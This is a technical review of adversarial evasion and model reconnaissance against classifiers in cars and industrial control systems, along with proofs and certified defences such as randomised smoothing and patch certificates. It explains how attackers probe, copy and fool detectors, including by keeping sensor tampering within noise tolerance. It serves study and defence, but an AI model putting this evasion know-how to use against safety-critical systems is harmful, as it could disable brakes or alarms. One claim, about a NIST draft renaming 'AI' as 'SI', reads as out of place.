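# Adversarial Perturbations and Model Reconnaissance Against Machine-Learning Classifiers in Cyber-Physical Systems

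## Classifiers in physical systems and how they are evaded

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and acts on a physical process. Examples include cars with driver assistance, water plants, power grids and insulin pumps. Many of these systems now contain a classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns each input to a category. Classifiers include object detectors, which find and label things in an image, such as stop signs, and anomaly detectors, which label data, such as a minute of pump readings, as "normal" or "attack".

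An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate, usually small or inconspicuous change to an input that makes a model give a wrong output. Evasion means using such changes to cause errors in a deployed model without altering the model itself. Evasion predates deep learning. Researchers showed in 2004 that it worked on simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Errors by a classifier in a physical system can have worse consequences than an unwanted email, such as an unapplied brake or a silent alarm.

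### From sensor to actuator

In a car approaching a stop sign, for example, a camera turns light from the sign into an array of pixel values, and a detector outputs a box around part of the image with the label "stop sign". A controller combines that label with the car's speed and other data and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the brake. Someone who wants the car to keep going could alter the scene (the sign or something near it), or interfere with the sensor or the network that carries data between the car's components. Altering the scene requires no access to the car.

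An industrial plant has a longer chain of components, and the classifier often monitors that chain from outside it. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), uses the example of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which is a common way to run plants and utilities from a control room. A level sensor in a tank produces an analogue signal. A remote terminal unit digitises the signal and sends it by wire or radio to a central server, which issues commands to programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that drive pumps and valves. Operators follow the process on a screen called the human-machine interface, and a "historian" server keeps the log. In the survey's diagram, the model takes in the monitored sensor readings and network packets and labels them "malicious" or "benign".

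Evasion therefore refers to two different events. In the car, a wrong label feeds directly into the control decision. A wrong label in the plant keeps the alarm silent, but the attacker must also arrange whatever does the damage.

The attack surface, meaning the set of places where an adversary can get in, has a physical layer of sensors and actuators and a network layer of data traffic. The adversary can reach the model's input and output only through one of these layers. Wang and colleagues consider this surface wider than in other uses of machine learning because plants keep connecting more devices to the internet, operators increasingly link control networks to office networks, and many older devices lack strong security. However, to alter live data, an attacker must intercept a reading, compute a change and pass the result on before the system expects it. Wang and colleagues expect a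 high failure rate in systems that communicate quickly.

### Evasion and its neighbours

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier f gives to an input x. The evader looks for a change δ, inside some permitted set S, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δ ∈ S.

In a targeted attack, the adversary wants one particular wrong label t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. Certified robustness is a proof that, for a given x, f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in S. In a plant, x is typically data from an attack already under way, and the adversary wants the classifier to label it "normal".

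Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion happens at deployment, violates the integrity of the model's output, and requires some control over the data the model receives. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model's parameters during training, which causes errors later. The distinction is less clear for models that keep learning after deployment. An adversary can feed such a model slowly drifting inputs until retraining has shifted what it classifies as normal. Wang and colleagues list this tactic as "adversarial concept drift" and "boiling frog".

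Jamming or blinding a sensor, for instance by shining a strong light into a camera, also differs from evasion, although the result may look the same from outside. It deprives the system of a usable measurement, so it would work just as well if the classifier were replaced with another one. An evasion attack may fail after such a replacement because it depends on where the original model's boundary between categories lies.

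The NIST taxonomy excludes ordinary computer intrusion, which it leaves to traditional cybersecurity. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, altered the machines' output frequencies and hid the damage by replaying recorded normal data to the monitoring systems. It did not compute a perturbation against a classifier. In plants, however, evasion usually requires intrusion. The survey's standard assumption is that the attacker is already inside the internal network and can read, intercept and modify traffic. Such an attacker can do a good deal of harm without evading a classifier, and evasion mainly delays detection.

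On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2025 taxonomy, with comments open until 18 December. According to the announcement, the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions on its own, and adds an index of those attacks. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The draft keeps the 2025 taxonomy's overall arrangement by method, life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the announcement mentions no change to the terms for classifiers.

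### What the attacker may change

The permitted set S carries most of the difference between a result on a computer and a result in the world.

An attacker can change every pixel of an image file independently. By convention, researchers limit the change so that the picture looks unaltered to a person. One common limit allows no pixel to change by more than a small amount ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image. Others cap the overall size of the change or the number of altered pixels.

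An attacker who alters a printed sign can change only its surface, which a camera then photographs from varying distances and angles and in varying light. If s is the sign, δ the change, and v(s) the image that the camera records under viewing conditions v, the attacker needs f(v(s + δ)) ≠ f(v(s)) for most of the conditions the car will meet, whereas someone editing an image file needs to succeed on only one input x. Object detectors are even harder to evade because the attack has to succeed in many candidate boxes at different scales. Invisibility matters less, however, because people can see stickers on a road sign and still read it correctly.

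Linked sensor readings impose limits of another kind. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with eight devices, A to H, whose values obey

D = A + B, F = D + 3, G = 2E, H = C + F + G.

Four equations relate the eight values, so only four can vary freely. If reading B rises by one unit, D, F and H must each rise by one too, or the readings contradict one another. An attacker who can alter only B therefore cannot make a change that satisfies the equations exactly. But real sensors are noisy, so a detector has to tolerate small mismatches, and the attacker can make changes within that tolerance. Network packets are also constrained. Changing an address or a port number breaks the communication, although the sending rate can vary. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of network-security classifiers in which attacks developed for continuous data, such as images, produced infeasible inputs.

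The survey also proposes using these links for defence, by adding sensors, some of them decoys, so that an intruder has more links to discover and preserve. It found few studies that had tried this, and suggests that the need for a physical testbed may deter researchers.

Some studies add δ to the raw input, and others add it to the features that software computes from that input. There may be no physical signal that would produce the altered features, so a successful attack on features is weak evidence that an attacker could evade the classifier on a real machine.

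### How an adversary learns about the model

Finding a suitable δ requires some knowledge of f. Model reconnaissance is everything an adversary does to learn how a target model decides, from reading public documents to sending it test inputs. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, divides this activity among several "tactics". In the July 2026 release, the adversary's aim in Reconnaissance is to "gather information about the AI system" for planning later operations. In AI Model Access, the aim is to "gain some level of access to an AI model", which may range from full knowledge of its internals to access to the place where its data come from. In AI Attack Staging, the adversary uses this knowledge and access "to tailor the attack", for example by training a stand-in model. MITRE considers some staging hard to mitigate because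 it takes place offline, on the adversary's own computers.

For a physical machine, it helps to group these activities by how close they bring the adversary to the model and what the owner might notice.

| What the adversary does | Nearest technique in MITRE's catalogue | Maturity label | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads papers, technical blogs and other public material | Search Open Technical Databases | Demonstrated | Usually nothing |
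| Sends the model inputs and records its outputs | AI Model Inference API Access | Realized | Unusual traffic, if someone monitors the interface |
| Uses the product and watches its behaviour | AI-Enabled Product or Service | Realized | Little, since it resembles normal use |
| Obtains the model itself, for instance from a device | Full AI Model Access | Demonstrated | Nothing, if the adversary bought the device |

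The labels range from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized" and apply to AI systems of all kinds, so the "realized" label on querying does not mean that anyone has queried a water plant's anomaly detector.

A query is one input sent to a model to observe its response. A cloud service may answer thousands of queries an hour, returning a label and a confidence score each time. A car has no such interface for the public, but its owner can place an object in front of it and watch the dashboard, though this is slower and gives less detailed information. A plant's anomaly detector may give an outsider no response at all, and Wang and colleagues consider free querying a challenging assumption in cyber-physical systems. MITRE points out that an adversary with access to a device can check an attack once and then use it against many devices that run copies of the same model. This matters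 a great deal for mass-produced cars and medical devices, but much less for a plant whose operator trained the detector on that plant's data.

### Levels of attacker knowledge

Researchers call an attack white-box, grey-box or black-box depending on whether the attacker has full, partial or no knowledge of the model's internals. Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition of grey-box or black-box attacks, so they wrote their own, which differ from NIST's.

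| | Wang and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, internal settings and training data all known | Full knowledge of the system, which can include its defences |
| Grey-box | Part or all of the training data; perhaps the type of model; ability to query | Anything in between, such as the architecture without the parameters, or data that resemble the training data |
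| Black-box | No knowledge of the model, but possibly part or all of the training data | Minimal or no knowledge; perhaps the ability to query |

Readers can misinterpret the bottom row. A study classified as black-box in the survey may have given the attacker the plant's entire training set, on the reasoning that an intruder could collect it by listening to the network for long enough. This is a grey-box attack under NIST's definitions. The attacker's strength is therefore clear from a study's stated assumptions but not from its label alone.

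The survey excludes white-box attacks from its review of attacks on the grounds that an attacker would very rarely obtain complete knowledge of the model, which makes such attacks less realistic in a working system. This is plausible for water plants and substations, but less so for products that include a copy of the model. The survey's own list of attackers also includes insiders who may know the model's architecture, parameters and training data, and its review of defences does cover white-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason for studying these attacks: they show how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary, whether or not that adversary is likely to appear.

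### Surrogates, transfer and adaptive attacks

An attacker who cannot inspect the target can still use white-box methods by building a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, and computing perturbations against it. A perturbation transfers if it is made against one model and also fools another. In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy or closely approximate the target, using its responses or the device that holds it, and a good copy makes an excellent surrogate.

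Most of the black-box attacks that Wang and colleagues reviewed work this way. The studies that reported a success rate for transferred attacks put it between about 73% and 100%. As Wang and colleagues state, however, the attacker in these studies had all or nearly all of the training data and trained the surrogate on it. The results therefore show that transfer works for an attacker who has already eavesdropped for a long time, but not how well it would work for one who has not. The range also pools studies with different data, models and limits on δ.

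An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Testing a defence without adaptive attacks shows little, because an attacker who learns of the defence will try to get round it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks in their inventors' own tests and then failed against stronger ones. Stopping a standard attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than stopping people who were trying to break it.

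### Model-level and system-level effects

A model-level effect is a wrong output from the classifier, while a system-level effect is a wrong action or display by the whole machine. It is easy to overlook the need to show how the first leads to the second, and one of the survey's own illustrations omits this explanation.

In that illustration, a detector predicts the next level reading of an acid tank and raises an alarm when the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than 5 cm. The true level is 58 cm and the detector predicts 60 cm, but the attacker adds 12 cm to the reading. The resulting reading of 70 cm is 10 cm above the prediction, which sets off the alarm. When the attacker also alters a second, related sensor, the gap falls to 3 cm and the alarm stays off. Wang and colleagues then describe the tank as overflowing, but the example only shows that the attack evades the detector.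 A false reading does not add acid to the tank, and 70 cm is below the 80 cm they give as its maximum. Whether the tank overflows depends on how the controller and the operators respond to the reading, and in many plants a high level reading would shut off the inflow.

The same gap appears in attack success rates. The rate is the share of attempts that cause the intended error, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a sticker defeats a sign detector in 90% of video frames, and a car records 50 frames on its approach. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the controller brakes on a single correct detection, the attack's success rate is therefore 90% per frame but about 0.5% per approach. A controller that requires several correct frames in a row would miss the sign far more often, even though the detector's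 per-frame failure rate is the same.

### What the 2023 survey covers and where it found gaps

Wang and colleagues focused on work from 2018 to March 2023 and considered attacks through sensor and actuator readings and network traffic, but not attacks on wireless signals. The attacks they covered were mainly those that make a model wrong, rather than those that make it unusable or steal it. Much of the network research they included used general internet traffic, because few data sets exist for specialised industrial control protocols. They argue that the lessons carry over, which is reasonable for the floods and scans common to both settings but less certain for anything tied to a physical process.

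The review mainly criticises how attacks and defences were tested. Apart from some work on local testbeds, researchers used public data sets, some of them severely outdated, and each team generated its own adversarial inputs, so no benchmark allows a comparison between teams. Reported metrics also vary, and a success rate alone doesn't show how large the change was or how long it took to compute. The review recommends trying future attacks on real testbeds or working systems. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data, was the most common defence, and it protected mainly against the type of attack used in training.

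The research gap most specific to these systems is the role of human operators. An attack that gets past the model may still show up on the operator's screen as an odd bump in a curve. Most of the studies measured only the model's performance, and the survey found no research on how operators' perception affects the success of an attack or a defence. The closest work it found dealt with fake sensor signals that imitate a sensor's usual pattern of rises and falls.

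## Proofs about probing a classifier and about guaranteed robustness

### How many queries evasion takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, were the first to ask how many queries an adversary needs to find a low-cost input that a classifier accepts as harmless. Their running example is a spammer whose ideal sales message is blocked by a filter, and every change that might get the message through makes it sell less. A cost function a(x) measures that loss for input x. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all inputs the classifier accepts, and the adversary wants an accepted input whose cost is at most k times this minimum. Lowd and Meek consider the task feasible if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of a full description of the classifier and the starting inputs.

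In their proofs, the adversary knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any combination of feature values, and receives a correct label every time. The adversary also starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts.

Lowd and Meek's main result concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the adversary can get as close to the minimal cost as they like with polynomially many queries. This is possible because the lowest-cost way to cross a flat boundary is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and the adversary can estimate the relative weights from the answers to queries.

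Features that take only the values 0 and 1 make it much harder to copy the classifier. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. If every change counts equally, however, polynomially many queries are still enough to find an input that evades the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They also describe a classifier that accepts exactly two inputs, where the adversary already has the less preferred one. Queries give no clue to the other, so only luck or an exhaustive search would find it.

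Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers that split the input space into two sets, one of which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Several simple anomaly detectors are of this kind, such as one that draws a sphere around normal data and raises an alarm for anything outside. For convex sets in general, learning the whole boundary takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues proved that an attacker needs only polynomially many queries to find an input that evades detection with nearly the smallest possible change, when change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. This holds whichever of the two sets is convex.

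Evading a classifier can take fewer queries than copying it because the adversary has less to find out. After any series of queries, many classifiers are still consistent with the answers. An adversary who wants a copy has to continue until the remaining candidates agree nearly everywhere, while one who wants to evade can stop after finding an input that needs little modification and that all the candidates would accept, even if large regions are still unexplored. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector that is hard to copy is also hard to evade.

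These assumptions fit a public spam filter better than a physical machine. Nelson and colleagues assume the classifier is fixed and deterministic, and they put no restriction on what the adversary submits. They also leave secrecy out of the analysis, although they note that queries built around the intended attack make its purpose easier to infer. In a water plant, each query has to pass through live sensor traffic and may produce no visible response, so even a polynomial number of queries could be far too many. The theorems also do not extend to deep neural networks in general, because neither side of a network's decision boundary has to be convex. For those networks, the evidence consists of measured query counts.

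### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier also gives the simplest account of why small perturbations work at all. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the features and the w's are the weights. If an adversary may change each feature by at most ε, the largest possible shift in the score is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which they get by moving every feature in the direction that its weight favours. With 1,000 features, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. Changing one feature alone would shift the score by only 0.001.

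Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each feature moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03, roughly a thirtieth of the adversary's. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on sensitivity, similarly observes that small adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

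The argument depends on how many features the adversary controls. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of values, and a person editing the file can change all of them. The output of a detector that reads 50 sensors with the same weights would shift by at most 0.05, and an intruder who controls three of those sensors could shift it by at most 0.003. Detectors that read a window of time are more exposed, since 50 sensors with 60 readings each make 3,000 features.

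Deep networks aren't linear, but something similar happens in them. Each layer can amplify a change in its input, and these amplifications multiply. According to Brau and colleagues, one of the two groups that discovered the problem in neural networks calculated very large upper limits on this amplification. A large upper limit means that a network could be fragile, but it doesn't prove that it is, because the true amplification may be much lower.

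### Whether perturbations must exist

The linear argument doesn't establish whether a better classifier could avoid the problem. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that, under certain conditions, no classifier can avoid it. They assume that a generator produces the data from d hidden factors, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The generator must also be smooth, so that small changes in the hidden factors cause only small changes in the data. In the simplest version, moving the hidden factors by a distance t moves the data by at most L × t, for some constant L.

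Suppose also that the classifier assigns no more than half of the data to any one class. Then, whatever the classifier, the share of inputs whose label some perturbation of size η or less can change is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this comes to 0.83. If the data are scaled to have the same average size as the hidden factors, a typical input has size about √d. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, a change of about 2% of the input's size is enough for at least 83% of inputs. With d = 100 the figure is about 20%, which is not a small perturbation.

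The proof relies on a geometric property of the normal distribution and assumes nothing about how the classifier works. If a region holds half of the probability, at least 95% of the rest lies within a distance of 2 from it. When the dimension d is large, 2 is small compared with √d, so nearly every point is close to a boundary, wherever the boundary lies.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the theorem with real classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, using a generator with 100 hidden factors. According to the theorem, at least a quarter of the images have a label-changing perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's size. The corresponding perturbation size was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for one with adversarial training. Networks of that time were far more fragile than the theorem requires, so the theorem cannot be the main reason for their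 fragility.

Fawzi and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their theorem, which applies to any classifier, including a person. If human vision withstands small perturbations, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many hidden factors.

Their experiments used only images, so whether the theorem applies to plant data has to be judged by checking its assumptions. One difficulty is the number of hidden factors, d. Physical laws tie sensor readings together, and only four values can vary freely in Wang and colleagues' eight-device example. With d = 4, the typical size of the data is about 1.9, so a perturbation of size 2 exceeds this and the guarantee is empty. A big plant has more free values, though probably far fewer than its sensor count suggests. Another difficulty is that pumps and valves make the data jump when they switch on or off. The theorem allows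 for jumps, but it then covers only perturbations larger than the jump.

An anomaly detector also violates the condition that no class exceeds half, since most data are normal, but the general form of the theorem covers this case. If the detector labels 99% of the data "normal", the guaranteed share of inputs within 2L of a label change falls to about 37%, from 95% for two equal classes. For the 1% labelled "attack", the guaranteed share is more than 99%, and an evader wants to change the label from "attack" to "normal". However, this guarantee holds only for attack-like data that the plant's own generator would produce. An intruder who drains a tank may create readings far from any seen in the plant's normal operation, and the theorem does not apply to those.

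### Why a perturbation for one model fools another

Fawzi and colleagues used the same set-up to prove a theorem about transfer between two classifiers. With a slightly stricter limit on class size, the proportion of inputs for which a single perturbation changes both labels is at least the earlier bound minus twice the share of the data on which the two classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 5% of the data, the bound drops from 0.83 to 0.73. Accurate classifiers must agree on most inputs, so under these assumptions accuracy alone makes shared perturbations unavoidable.

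The theorem shows that some perturbation fools both models, but an attacker who searches on a surrogate may find a different one that does not fool the target. The shared perturbation may also cause the two models to output different wrong labels, so the theorem does not cover attacks that aim at a particular label. The doubts about smooth generators apply here too.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed another explanation, which extends the linear argument. They argued that models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with the other's. In the example with 1,000 features, suppose a second model also has weights of size 0.1, but the signs match for only 750 of them. The perturbation then shifts the second model's score by 0.5 instead of 1.0. With 500 matches, it has no effect. The objection is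 that deep networks with different designs have no weights to match up, and two networks can agree on nearly all ordinary data without responding similarly to small changes, as the explanation requires.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that perturbations transfer between models because images contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people don't notice. Different models learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that alters them fools all of those models. As evidence, the researchers trained a network on images that looked mislabelled to a person but whose perturbations matched the labels, and the network did well on ordinary photographs. Preetum Nakkiran replied that year with perturbations that fool one model but do not transfer to others. Shared patterns may explain much of the transfer, but some perturbations evidently exploit quirks of a single model.

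Under all three accounts, an attack on a physical system should transfer best when the surrogate and the target learned from similar data. This favours an attacker who can obtain public road-sign images over one who needs a particular plant's private logs.

### Randomised smoothing

Defenders want the opposite kind of theorem, a certificate of robustness, which is hard to obtain for an ordinary neural network. Brau and colleagues note that exactly verifying networks built from the most common type of unit is NP-complete, which they think rules it out for real-time use on any network of interesting size. Faster methods that check a simplified version of the problem are still too slow for real-time use.

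Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty by replacing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g. To label an input x, imagine many copies of x with random noise added to every value. The classifier g returns the label that f gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and independent for each value. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common label to a noisy copy, or a lower bound on that probability. Let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, or an upper bound on it. Then g gives the same label to every perturbed input as long as the perturbation is smaller than

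R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The size of a perturbation is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The theorem works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the average output of f can differ between them. Cohen and colleagues identified the worst case, in which the boundary of f is flat and at right angles to the shift. With two labels, the probability of the top one then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. This stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 1.16 in the example. They also proved that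 R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

Since the theorem assumes nothing about f, it applies to networks of any size or design. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The sample size also limits the radius. At that level of confidence, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of at most about 3.8σ, and a unanimous vote of 200 copies at most about 1.8σ.

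### What smoothing costs while the machine is running

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card to certify one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.5 km in that time. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The work splits easily across many processors, but a car has fewer of them than a data centre.

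A machine can also take the vote without computing the radius. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The smoothed classifier is just as robust when nobody computes the radius, so a manufacturer could certify test images in advance and run only the vote on the road. However, Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary could push the vote close to a tie and force frequent abstentions. A car would then need a safe rule for acting without a label.

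Researchers have tried to reduce the computation that certification requires or to raise the certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. *RRISE* explores an estimator that shares information across inputs instead of starting from scratch for each one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that need less computation, but their guarantee is "marginal", meaning it holds on average over inputs and not for each one separately. This weakens security, because an adversary picks the inputs and can concentrate on those where the guarantee fails.

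Other work uses more computation to improve accuracy. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, an image generator removes the noise from each copy before the classifier receives it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds a way to train the classifier to withstand errors in the noise estimate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits and one of the easiest tests in the field, this training achieved 92.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best competing method. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies denoising to ImageNet in 20 steps.

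*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also applied smoothing, and tested the smoothed detector against perturbations transferred from a surrogate. The detector's measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points on one data set. Part of the gap arose because each certificate used a sample of only 200 copies, and part because measured robustness counted only inputs that the detector had initially labelled correctly. The attacks were also not adaptive, so the true robustness lies somewhere between the two figures.

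### Certificates from a single pass

A different approach builds the limit on sensitivity into the network. Suppose that a change of size t in the input can never change the vector of output scores by more than L × t. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If the highest score exceeds the second-highest by a margin M, then no perturbation of ℓ2 size up to

M / (L√2)

can change the label. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. The network has already computed both scores, so the certificate costs almost nothing extra, and it is certain instead of probable.

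Networks designed to give these certificates are less accurate. An ordinary network also has a Lipschitz constant in most cases, but its exact value is unknown, and the estimates that are easy to compute are so high that the resulting certificates cover only tiny perturbations. Designers therefore restrict every layer so that it cannot amplify changes, and train the network to produce large margins. The attention layers in transformers, the design behind most large models today, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those for other image networks.

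*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) improved on the best previous results of this kind by scaling such networks up to two billion parameters. The table compares its figures with the 2019 smoothing results. Radii are measured with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Work | Images | Certified radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Certain |
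| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Certain |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Certain |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Certain |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 99.9% confidence |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 99.9% confidence |

The 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1.0 is a large improvement on 14.2%, the previous best for a network of this type. Smoothing had already reached 37% seven years earlier, though with a weaker guarantee and about 100,000 times as many passes through the network. A system that must react within a fraction of a second cannot yet have both fast certificates and the higher certified accuracy. With either method, the protected classifier makes many more ordinary mistakes than an unprotected one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* starts from an ImageNet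 classifier that is right 88.6% of the time.

The radii are also tiny compared with the changes made in a physical attack. ImageNet networks commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. A sticker that covers 2% of such an image and changes those values by half of the full range has an ℓ2 size of about 27, far larger than any certified radius in the table.

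### Certificates against patches

Patch certificates limit the area of a change instead of its magnitude, which describes a sticker much better. The adversary may change the pixels inside one square in any way, anywhere in the image, as long as the square covers no more than a stated share of the image.

The best-known method is PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with masks and compares the resulting labels. The defender chooses the masks so that any permitted patch, wherever it is, is completely covered by at least one of them. To certify a clean test image, the defender checks that the classifier still gives the correct label under every pair of masks.

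If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch can make the defence return a wrong label. When the first mask hides the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly whichever second mask the defence adds. If the first mask leaves part of the patch visible and the classifier gives a wrong label, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label. The defence therefore accepts a dissenting label only if it stays the same under every second mask.

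*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that in 2022 PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and certified 62.1% of them against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. *CertMask* (2025) also relies on masks and uses patches of 1%, 2% and 3% on ImageNet, so the patch sizes studied have stayed small.

PatchCleanser worked less well on road signs than on photographs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied it to a German set of traffic-sign images, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. The original method certified only 1.7% of the images with one network and 4.8% with another, because normally trained networks often misclassify a sign when a mask hides part of it. Training on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and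 2.4 points. In tests with adversarial patches, accuracy was 80.9% and 85.7%, compared with 72.8% and 74.6% for the original method. Those patches targeted the undefended network, so only the certified figures hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The gain is impressive, but at least 40% of the signs still have no certificate. If a sign 60 cm wide filled the whole picture, the permitted patch would be a square about 9 cm wide. The proof does not cover a larger sticker, or a second sticker too far from the first for one mask to hide both. Certification took 666 passes through the network per image, which matches 36 single masks plus their 630 pairs. Because this took so much computation, the test used 2,000 of the 12,630 available images. All of the patches were digital.

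### What a certificate leaves uncovered in a physical scene

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but a stable label can still be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label with the same probability. Smoothing would certify all of its outputs even though they would be useless.

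A certificate concerns changes to the image that the classifier receives. If someone put a sticker on a stop sign last night, the car's first image of the sign already contains the sticker, and the car has no clean image for comparison. The classifier may label the sign "speed limit" and issue a valid certificate that no small further change would alter this label. Cullen and colleagues add that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, since they often lie close to a decision boundary, but no theorem guarantees this.

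Certified accuracy on a test set avoids part of the problem, because the defender knows the correct labels and starts from clean images. It supports the claim that, for a certain share of scenes like those in the test, no change within the limit would have caused a misclassification. How well this claim holds on a particular road depends on how well the test images represent the weather, dirt, distances and camera there.

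The limit may also be the wrong one. Cullen and colleagues show how a certificate for one measure of size weakens under another. For an image with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 guarantees protection against an adversary who changes every value only if each change is at most 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003 of the full range, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rotating or shifting an object changes many pixels by a lot, even when a person would barely notice, so certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover it. Driving toward a sign produces such changes without any adversary.

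Certificates can help an attacker, because anyone who sees the certified radius for an input knows that a search within that radius would be pointless. A product that displayed the radius would therefore aid reconnaissance. Cullen and colleagues recommend that only trusted users have access to it.

More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" leads buyers to drop other precautions. They acknowledge the objection that some provable protection is better than none, but answer that a false sense of security could do more harm than the certificate does good. They offer no measurements to support this prediction about how organisations behave. The technical limits hold whether or not the prediction is right.

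In an industrial plant, the main difficulty is that the attacker is not naturally limited to small perturbations. An intruder who can rewrite a level reading can write any number, constrained by the need to agree with the other sensors and with the detector's prediction. In the acid-tank example from Wang and colleagues' survey, the attacker added 12 cm to a reading. A certificate covering changes of up to 1 cm would have remained valid but would not have applied to the attack. A more useful proof would cover changes of any size to a given set of compromised sensors, as a patch certificate covers every change within a square.

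## Digital experiments on probing a model and detecting the probing

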